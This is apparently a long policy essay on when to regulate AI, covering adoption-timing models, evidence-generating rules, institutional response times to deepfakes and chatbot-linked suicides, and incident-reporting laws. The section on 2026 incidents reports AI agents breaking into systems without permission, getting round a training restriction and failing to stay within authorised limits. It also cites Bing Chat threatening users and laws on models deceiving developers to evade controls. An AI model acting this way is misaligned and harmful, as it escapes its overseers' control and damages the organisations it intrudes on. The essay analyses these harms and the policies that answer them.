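Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools, which may be unable to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that pupils learn less. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a disaster does more harm the later it comes.

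A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain each year exceeds

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the lasting loss if it is caught by a disaster).

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if it is dangerous, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the paper's example these are 20%, 5% and 50%, so the gain must exceed 0.5% of the lasting loss. *μ* falls with each year without a disaster. After twenty such years it is about 8%, and the gain need only exceed 0.2% of the loss.

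They assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year and that a disaster costs a sector between one and five times what the new technology produces there. The table gives the best adoption path for two rates of improvement. The times for the first switch follow from their formula.

| | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | After about 18 years | After about 9 years |
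| All sectors have switched | After about 40 years | After almost 60 years |

The faster a technology improves, the longer society should take to adopt it everywhere, if the damage it could do is large compared with what it produces. A faster-improving technology would do more damage in a disaster, and its distant benefits are so large that a few years' delay hardly reduces their total value. When the possible damage is relatively small, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

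Unregulated firms would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, a social media company could profit from disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a government could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allowing it in the others.

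The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and the paper advises caution in interpreting its conclusions. Part of the delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting forgoes almost no benefit in the early years. The model also assumes that everyone notices a disaster when it happens, which is a more serious problem for slow harms. If nine disasters in ten went unnoticed, twenty years without a noticed disaster would lower the probability of danger only from 20% to 19%. Emery Hayhurst overlooked the possibility that harm from leaded petrol could go unnoticed.

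In that model, people learn as time passes, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people can learn only from real use. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess except through real use.

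His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of noticing the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI. Suppose the chance that AI is harmful is one in three, and full use brings benefits of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4 per period. Full use for one period loses a third on average, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt it. But full use in the first period is certain to reveal any harm, and the planner can then stop. There is a two-thirds chance that AI is safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, so adopting it fully at once gains a third on average over both periods. Ignoring discounting, immediate full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 40%, compared with 25% for a planner who cannot learn.

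If adoption is irreversible, the possibility of learning favours partial adoption for both optimists and pessimists. Suppose two planners assume the same benefits and damage, but one sees a 20% chance of harm and the other a 26% chance. If no learning were possible, the first would adopt AI everywhere and the second would refuse it altogether. When learning is possible, the first should begin with two-thirds of the economy and the second with a little under half. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

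He is right that people learn little from a pause about harms that appear only in use. But his model assumes that full use reveals the harm by the end of the first period, in time to stop. A harm that takes twenty years to appear would not be revealed in time, and faster adoption would only expose more people to it. More use also does not always bring more information, because comparing users with non-users is most informative when about half of people use AI, and impossible once everyone does.

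Gans also considers two kinds of preparation that do not depend on the speed of adoption. Governments can invest in ways to reduce the damage, such as better computer security or support for people who lose their jobs, which makes it less important to learn about harms early. They can also fund research on alternative designs for AI. Otherwise, as in Collingridge's dilemma, they may discover a harm only after the dominant design is too far ahead to replace.

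Which model is more useful therefore depends on whether a laboratory could detect the harm before anyone uses the technology.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the value of a delay depends on what people learn from it. Suppose wide use of an AI system brings benefits of 1 per period for two periods, and limited use brings 0.4 per period. With probability *p* the system is harmful, in which case wide use causes an irreversible loss *L* but limited use does no harm. If use is limited in the first period, people discover any harm with probability *q* and keep the limits. If they discover nothing, they allow wide use in the second period.

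Allowing wide use from the start is worth

2 − *pL*.

Limiting use first is worth

1.4 − 0.6*pq* − *p*(1 − *q*)*L*.

The 1.4 is one period of limited use and one of wide use. The next term is the benefit lost when people find a harm and keep the limits, and the last is the loss from a harm that they fail to find. Subtracting one value from the other shows that limiting first is better if

*pq*(*L* − 0.6) > 0.6.

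The left side is the chance that a harm exists and people find it, multiplied by what they save by finding it. The right side is the benefit that everyone gives up in the first period. If *p* is 5% and a period of limited use has a 50% chance of revealing the harm, *L* must exceed 24.6, or about 25 times the benefit of a period of wide use. If the chance of revealing the harm is only 10%, *L* must exceed 120.6.

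Even this comparison favors delay too much, because it leaves out a third option. Keeping the limits in both periods is worth 0.8 whatever the loss would have been. At a *q* of 50% and an *L* of 30, that is better than either wide use, which is worth 0.5, or limiting first, which is worth 0.64. With only two periods, limiting first is the best of the three only if *q* is above about 51%, and then only for some values of *L*. For smaller values of *q*, the best choice is either to allow wide use immediately or to keep the limits in both periods.

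Permanent limits look less attractive if the system could be useful for a long time. The next table extends the example to ten periods. Limits apply only in the first period unless people find a harm, and the probability of harm is still 5%.

| Irreversible loss *L* | Wide use immediately | Limit first, *q* = 10% | Limit first, *q* = 50% | Permanent limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
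| 200 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

With good detection, limiting first is the best choice in both rows. With poor detection, limiting first is worse than immediate wide use when the loss is 50, and far worse than permanent limits when the loss is 200. If a delay ends because nobody has found any harm, it protects people only from the harms they were likely to find, and mostly postpones the loss from well-hidden ones.

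A pause could still be useful if people spent it improving *q*, for instance by developing tests or recruiting a comparison group for a long study. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted laboratories to spend the six months on shared safety protocols. In six months, researchers could build some tests of a model's abilities, but they would learn almost nothing about effects that take years.

The example simplifies in ways that affect the answer. Nobody knows *p* or *L* for the gravest risks from AI, and people who disagree about AI will put in different numbers. The example also assumes that the whole loss becomes unavoidable as soon as wide use begins. If damage built up gradually instead, people could monitor wide use, for example by regularly testing radiologists without AI, and stop part of the way through. Monitoring would make immediate wide use more attractive, because people could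 keep most of the benefits and still avoid some of the loss.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI develops quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. If policymakers act too early, their measures may be ineffective or even harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend any policy.

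The reasons that evidence of harm comes late apply especially to slow harms. Tests before release often fail to predict what happens in use. In one study, language models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than other models, and their errors included unsafe medical advice, yet they did about as well on standard tests. Companies also have less reason to invest in safety when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, because other people bear most of the harm.

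Early rules can also miss their target. Some governments decide which models to regulate by how much computing power developers used to train them. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it use more computing power to answer a question, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than lawmakers expected. This mistake is much easier to correct if lawmakers can adjust the threshold without passing a new law.

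Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers respond with "highly committal policy." Casper and colleagues quote this claim, which is central to the paper. The seventeen wanted researchers to list the ways AI could do harm and to estimate how much risk it adds beyond existing technology. They also wanted a list of possible policies and a plan for which responses to use under which conditions. Such a plan could settle in advance how much evidence is enough to act, which might have helped with tobacco.

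This is a reasonable position. A highly committal policy is costly or difficult to reverse, and the option value calculations support caution with anything irreversible, including laws.

Casper and colleagues object that the four goals are too vague to tell when researchers have met them. They also point out that five of the seventeen had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. Those undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

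Their main reply is that the available evidence is biased, so a policy that relies on it will be biased too. Some of the bias comes from what companies choose to publish. In 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from the mistake. Companies also have a legal reason not to investigate, because an engineer's written warning can be used against the company in a lawsuit.

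Bias also arises because disasters without precedent leave no data. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986, and this record contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes in a row are weak evidence of safety. A shuttle with more than a one-in-four chance of failing on each launch would still have about a 5% chance of nine straight successes.

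### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would help to reduce that ignorance.

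They list fifteen such measures. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government, assess the risks and let independent experts do the same, monitor how people use the models after release, and report serious incidents. The law would protect employees who reveal violations. In a lawsuit, courts could compare a developer's records with its competitors', which would discourage developers from treating the paperwork as a formality.

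The two-period example shows that a rule needs much less proof of harm if it gives up little benefit. Suppose the possible loss is 50. Permanent limits give up benefits of 1.2, so they are better than wide use only if the probability of harm exceeds 2.4%. Suppose instead that a test before release reduces benefits by 0.01, catches half of harmful systems, and leads to limits only on systems that fail. The test is worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeds about 0.04%. That is about one-sixtieth of the probability needed to justify permanent limits, so someone who thinks harm is too unlikely to justify those limits could still support the test.

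False alarms weaken this case but do not defeat it. If the test also wrongly fails 5% of harmless systems, and those systems stay restricted, testing is worthwhile only above about 0.29%. Most of the cost comes from restricting systems that failed by mistake. A government can reduce that cost by requiring a second test before it restricts a system.

One objection is that the fifteen proposed measures would burden developers. Casper and his co-authors answer that process rules are much less burdensome than restrictions, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take some of the most demanding measures. That answer is convincing for the largest companies, but a small developer may have made no such promise and may have nobody to write the reports. The proposed rules would apply mainly to the most advanced systems, which reduces this problem.

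The claim that the drawbacks of registration are practically negligible compared with the dangers of AI for society goes too far. The drawbacks should be weighed against how much registration would reduce those dangers, because a register that nobody used would not reduce them at all, however large they were.

Critics also fear that reports will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy should not shield itself from information. They are right that keeping people uninformed is a poor way to prevent bad laws. But incident reports could still mislead the public unless developers also disclosed how many people used a system and what they used it for.

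Biased evidence can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Newspapers prefer frightening stories, and researchers who study dangers may get funding more easily if the dangers seem large. The case for process rules does not depend on which bias is stronger, because outsiders with access to a developer's data could correct either one.

AI safety researchers broadly support such rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among researchers from around the world, recommends that policymakers set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for the leading developers. These researchers would be among the main users of the data, so their support is unsurprising, but they are also well placed to know what information is missing.

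Most of the fifteen measures would be more useful against sudden harms than slow ones, because they document models, security and developers' precautions. A developer could describe its chatbot accurately and report every known incident without learning whether users were losing skills or friends. Finding that out would take a long study with a comparison group. Such a study would cost more than this reporting, and it would be worth the money only if a government or company was prepared to act on the result.

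## How quickly governments and companies have reacted to AI harms

T3 is the premise that institutions can respond in time once a harm has surfaced. It should be most likely to hold for AI's most conspicuous harms, where lawmakers can listen to victims and know what to prohibit. Legislators have now written laws specifically against sexual deepfakes and against chatbots that encourage suicide, so we can measure how long those laws took.

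### Sexual deepfakes

In late 2017 a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with famous women's faces inserted by software. *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here* (Cole, 2017) brought them to wider attention on 11 December. By mid-January 2018 other Reddit users had built an app that made the software easy to use, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*. On 31 January, The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018) reported that Reddit and the video host Gfycat had started removing the clips.

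Governments took much longer. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove an intimate image, real or faked, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to prepare before the US Federal Trade Commission began enforcing this requirement (FTC, 2026), with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The European Union's ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent took effect in December 2026.

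| Response | Date | Time since Cole's article |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Gfycat start removing videos | 31 January 2018 | 7 weeks |
| Trump signs the Take It Down Act | 19 May 2025 | 7 years 5 months |
| The 48-hour removal duty takes effect | 19 May 2026 | 8 years 5 months |
| The EU ban takes effect | 2 December 2026 | Almost 9 years |

The table makes lawmakers look slower than they were. Some American states acted earlier, including Virginia and California in 2019. In 2017 the harm was also fairly small, because few people knew how to make a convincing fake.

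The EU acted quickly after a scandal, banning sexualised deepfakes in about half a year. Around the start of 2026, the chatbot Grok briefly let users of the social network X make sexualised images of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico, attributes the ban to the resulting outrage. Legislators added the ban to a bill they were already considering, and it became law in July. By then, victims of less famous tools had been waiting for years.

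The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans companies from offering AI systems intended to make non-consensual nude images. It also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services.

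A law can take effect without reducing the harm it targets. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected the picture for its content, and six produced a nude image for free. Because the law protects only identifiable people, the test does not prove that the sites broke it, but their main safeguard seems to be asking users to confirm that they have consent.

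It was too early to judge the ban on the day it took effect, but some of the authorities that must enforce it were not ready. Fifteen months after the AI Act's deadline for appointing regulators, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed theirs, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

Victims can fail to notice even this highly visible harm. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked four men and 46 women, about one in six of the female members, to deepfake pornography. For most of them, the link was a page advertising nudification tools next to their portrait, or a search result whose content may no longer be online. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time of the search. The researchers object that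 EU law applies only after the harm and relies on victims to find and report the images.

The American law has the same weakness, but it shortens the response to each new case. In 2018 a victim had to hope that a platform would cooperate, while a victim who makes a valid request today can expect removal within two days. The procedure is a form of early action for future victims, though it came too late for people whose faked pictures had already spread.

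### Suicides linked to chatbots

In late March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a father in his thirties had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. According to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, his widow was convinced that he would still be alive without those conversations, and the Belgian state secretary for digitalisation called the case "a grave precedent". The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), is dated 30 March. The widow's belief does not prove that the chatbot caused his death, but officials knew of the possible danger within days of the first report.

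California's SB 243, the first American law of its kind, took effect on 1 January 2026, two years and nine months later. State senator Steve Padilla introduced it on 30 January 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and to remind children that the chatbot is a machine. Families can sue companies that do not comply.

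The deaths of two teenagers drove the bill forward. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* describes how he campaigned for it with the mother of Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old who had become attached to a character on Character.AI before his death. In August 2025, after learning of the death of another teenager, Adam Raine, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature. Both chambers passed the bill the following month, by 59 votes to 1 and 33 to 3. Reactive governance worked in the sense that it produced a law with hardly any opposition, but it depended on these deaths happening first.

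Companies changed their products before the law took effect. Rough estimates by Mengesha and colleagues suggest that harmful replies in American conversations about suicide or self-harm had become much rarer by the last three months of 2025. OpenAI was then facing a lawsuit from Raine's parents and could anticipate the bill, so the threat of legal action may explain much of the improvement. T3 does not require the response to come from a legislature. If these estimates are roughly right, the most useful response came from the company, about two and a half years after the Belgian report.

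From 1 July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report every year on the connection between chatbot use and suicidal thoughts. The reports could reveal a pattern that no single case would show, but they will not cover loneliness or dependence in users who never mention suicide.

California acted on chatbots much faster than Congress acted on deepfakes. This may be because legislators are learning to deal with AI, or because they move faster when children die, but two cases are too few to tell.

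### Break-ins by AI agents

AI agents entered computer systems without permission several times during tests in 2026. Companies reacted to these incidents long before any legislature could.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face knew by 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | 16 July |
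| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| An agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | To the government on 10 September |
| An OpenAI agent got round a restriction during training | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

The response to the Hugging Face break-in went fairly well. The company disclosed the break-in three days after it ended, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Detection took nine days. It helped that Hugging Face was a technology company and could recognise an intrusion.

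In the Medicare case, which went worse, at least six weeks passed before the access came to light, and the Australian government learned of it twelve weeks after it happened. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, which Anadolu Agency reported, covered events going back to April. Anthropic may have spent part of that interval investigating, so it is an upper limit on how long the earliest breach went undetected.

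All four incidents became known within months, as T1 requires. But two of them took weeks or months to surface, even though a break-in is about as acute as an AI harm can be, and the list leaves out any incidents that nobody found.

OpenAI moved to contain its agents on the day it identified them. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

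According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The decision came before any harm to the public, which supports the view that companies can act on warnings as well as on damage, at least when the warnings come from their own tests.

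The US government's main response was also quick. On 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Take It Down Act, by comparison, took seven years. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The Federal Trade Commission and a US senator had also opened inquiries, which may eventually lead to penalties or new rules.

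A company that pauses by choice also chooses when to resume. OpenAI, for example, said it would resume once it was confident of having better safeguards. Companies can also change voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive. Semafor reported that in February 2026, several months before these incidents, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The later pauses show that companies will sometimes accept a costly delay, but the incidents behind them were publicly embarrassing and the victims included a well-known company and government agencies. A slow loss of skill among users would put much less pressure on a developer to stop.

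### What the laws count as an incident

Some AI laws, such as California's SB 53, were passed before anyone had shown that one of the most advanced models had caused a catastrophe. SB 53 requires developers of these models to report certain incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. How far the law covers slow harms depends on its definitions.

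Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The law also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

The duty to report is somewhat broader. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers four kinds of event:

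- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury;
- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A single injury is enough for two of these types of incident, and deception counts even if it has harmed nobody. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition of an incident. An earlier version of the act would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

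Neither law therefore requires mass casualties before a developer has to report, but both cover only events, which excludes harm that accumulates. Suppose an advanced model gives bad medical advice that kills 60 people in 60 different towns over a year. The death toll exceeds the catastrophic threshold, but the deaths occur in 60 separate incidents, and the model has neither escaped control nor deceived its developer, so the developer would probably have nothing to report. Even the Hugging Face break-in is not clearly covered. It apparently injured nobody, so a duty to report it would depend mainly on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much they had increased the risk of a catastrophe.

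Reports under these laws would also do little to inform the public. Mengesha and his co-authors point out that the laws apply to only a handful of developers and do not require public disclosure. As of May 2026, they found no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York that required companies to report AI incidents.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" broadly, as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 to report a death and 15 to report anything else.

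Discrimination by hiring software could count as a serious incident under this definition because it breaches fundamental rights. But the definition requires an "incident or malfunctioning" that has already led to harm. If doctors lose skill because they rely on software that works as its maker promised, nothing has malfunctioned and there is no incident to report. A reporting deadline also has no effect until the company learns of the harm.

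A different part of the AI Act comes closest to covering slow harms. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include foreseeable negative effects on public health or on society as a whole. This definition does not require a single event, a particular number of deaths or proof that the harm has occurred, so in principle it could cover growing dependence on chatbots. The accompanying code of practice concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also requires developers to monitor their models after release but, as Mengesha's group notes, does not specify how to analyse the findings. A company could probably comply without running the long comparison that would reveal a slow harm.

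### The postponed European rules

The EU has delayed some of the rules most relevant to harms that victims cannot see. The AI Act classes systems used for hiring, credit scoring and education, among others, as high-risk. Their providers have to manage risks, keep records, check their data for bias and arrange for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a regulation postponing them entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley.

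Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the deadlines to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The EU's stated reason is that technical standards and national oversight bodies were late, which made compliance harder than expected. This is a fair reason, because a rule that companies do not know how to follow may produce a lot of paperwork and little protection.

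The same regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also bans nudification apps, which had caused an outcry. The postponed rules are meant to uncover harms such as biased hiring, which rejected applicants can rarely detect for themselves. This difference in treatment could have happened without anyone intending it. Legislators had a reason to act quickly after the scandal over the apps, but the high-risk rules still lacked technical standards, and no large group of identifiable victims was demanding that they arrive on time.

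The delay supports E3, the premise that effective rules take years to make and bring into force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and if the new deadline holds, its duties for hiring software will take effect more than six and a half years later. Those duties were meant to address harms early, so starting before a harm is proven does not guarantee that rules will take effect before the harm occurs.

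### Kolt on immediate and long-term risks

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, argued in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that proposals to regulate AI mainly targeted immediate risks and neglected broader, longer-term ones. He said the proposals did too little to address general-purpose systems that many other products rely on, the spread of AI to people who would misuse it, and damage to social and political institutions, for instance through worsening polarisation.

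He did not expect the market to fill these gaps, because AI companies compete to build more capable systems, and harm that spreads across society does not fall on them. In one of his examples, Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT soon after the chatbot's release because they looked reliable but were often wrong. Bad answers threatened the forum's usefulness, so it acted without a law requiring it to. If AI gradually made voters more hostile to each other, no company would have a comparable reason to respond.

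Kolt wanted regulators to prepare for large harms as public health authorities prepare for epidemics. He recommended that they use several kinds of measures that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, keep testing new ones, and give more weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits. Giving those outcomes extra weight could justify expensive measures against a very improbable disaster. Testing partly guards against this, because regulators could drop measures that did not work.

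Part of Kolt's criticism is now out of date. The final AI Act has rules for general-purpose models with systemic risks, and California and New York have passed laws aimed at catastrophes that have not happened. But Kolt uses "black swan", a term borrowed from the writer Nassim Taleb, to mean an unexpected event with extreme effects. His examples are the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, all of which people noticed immediately. Lawmakers have made the most progress on this kind of risk. Kolt's warning about institutions still mostly stands, because the American laws apply their thresholds to individual incidents, and the European rules that could cover gradual damage let companies decide how to look for it.

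### Whether the responses came in time

A defender of T3 can point out that each of these visible harms provoked a response. Platforms began removing deepfakes within weeks, chatbots became safer, and companies paused profitable work after their agents misbehaved. Legislators eventually passed laws by large majorities, and those laws should make the next response faster. This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that society will ignore AI's harms.

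The record is less reassuring about whether responses arrive before harm becomes irreversible. Lawmakers could take eight years over deepfakes and still protect future victims, because society as a whole faced no point of no return. If an AI agent could permanently damage a payment system within a week, even the 75 days before the White House accord would be far too long. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than people's ability to detect and block such use. If he is right, the time available to react to cyberattacks is shrinking while legislation takes as long as before.

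These intervals also come only from harms that eventually provoked a response, so their average understates the true lag. Suppose two harms surfaced ten years ago, and only one led to a law, after three years. Averaging the completed cases gives a lag of three years, although the other harm has gone ten years without a law. Among AI's harms, the difficulties of young workers may be a similar unresolved case, because researchers still disagree about the cause and the response lag has not begun.

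## Whether concern for future risks takes attention from present harms

Governments have been slow to deal with some of AI's present harms, and people who think those harms should come first often blame talk of future catastrophe. They may mean that such talk makes the public care less about present harms, or that it diverts money and legislators' time. Evidence could in principle settle both claims. A third claim, that present victims have a stronger moral right to help than possible future ones, could be true even if talk of future catastrophe distracts nobody.

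### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across subjects.

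Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. The P-values are adjusted because the researchers tested 69 hypotheses, and some would have looked significant by chance.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
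|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (P < 0.01) | Not reported | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not measured | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

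Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and did not reproduce the fall. Judging by its unadjusted P-value, its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. People in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

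Hoes and Gilardi conclude that stories about existential risk make people more worried about it without making them less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about people's opinions shortly after they read a few headlines, but it isn't evidence about budgets or laws. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than their paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

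The experiments also could not detect whether news about future risks displaces news about present harms, which is one of the more plausible kinds of distraction. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may have no room for one about biased hiring software, so its readers may never hear of the software. Participants in the experiments could not miss immediate harms in this way, because the questionnaire reminded everyone of them.

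News coverage gives some reason to doubt that concern for future risks takes much attention from present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) classed about 7% of the articles in its international sample under existential risks and 51% under societal risks. Existential risk did not dominate the coverage, though these shares do not show what newspapers would have printed if they had not covered it.

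Warnings of extinction may not be an effective way to mobilise people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

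The mental health theme also did poorly, mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average score was about zero, meaning people picked its other two messages as most and least compelling about equally often. The test only ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show whether any of them made people more or less concerned.

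Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilise the public for regulation, and their results support the kind of campaign they recommend. Researchers without that interest should repeat the test. Trippenbach and colleagues propose campaigning on jobs and children, then using the support to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. If they are right, concern about present harms would help with future ones. They warn that such a campaign could stall after winning superficial measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

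### Money and legislative time

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to focus on AI that does not yet exist. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

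They find the argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI did rise steeply, for example, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings of extinction do, and extra investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the dispute. Their criticism of the argument is fair, but a lack of evidence for distraction does not show that no distraction occurs.

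Counts of bills offer some evidence. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), 2.9% of the AI bills it tracked in American states in 2025 concerned frontier or foundation models, and 5.4% concerned "AI safety". Employment accounted for 9.6%, health for 8.8%, and high-risk or automated decisions for 11.7%.

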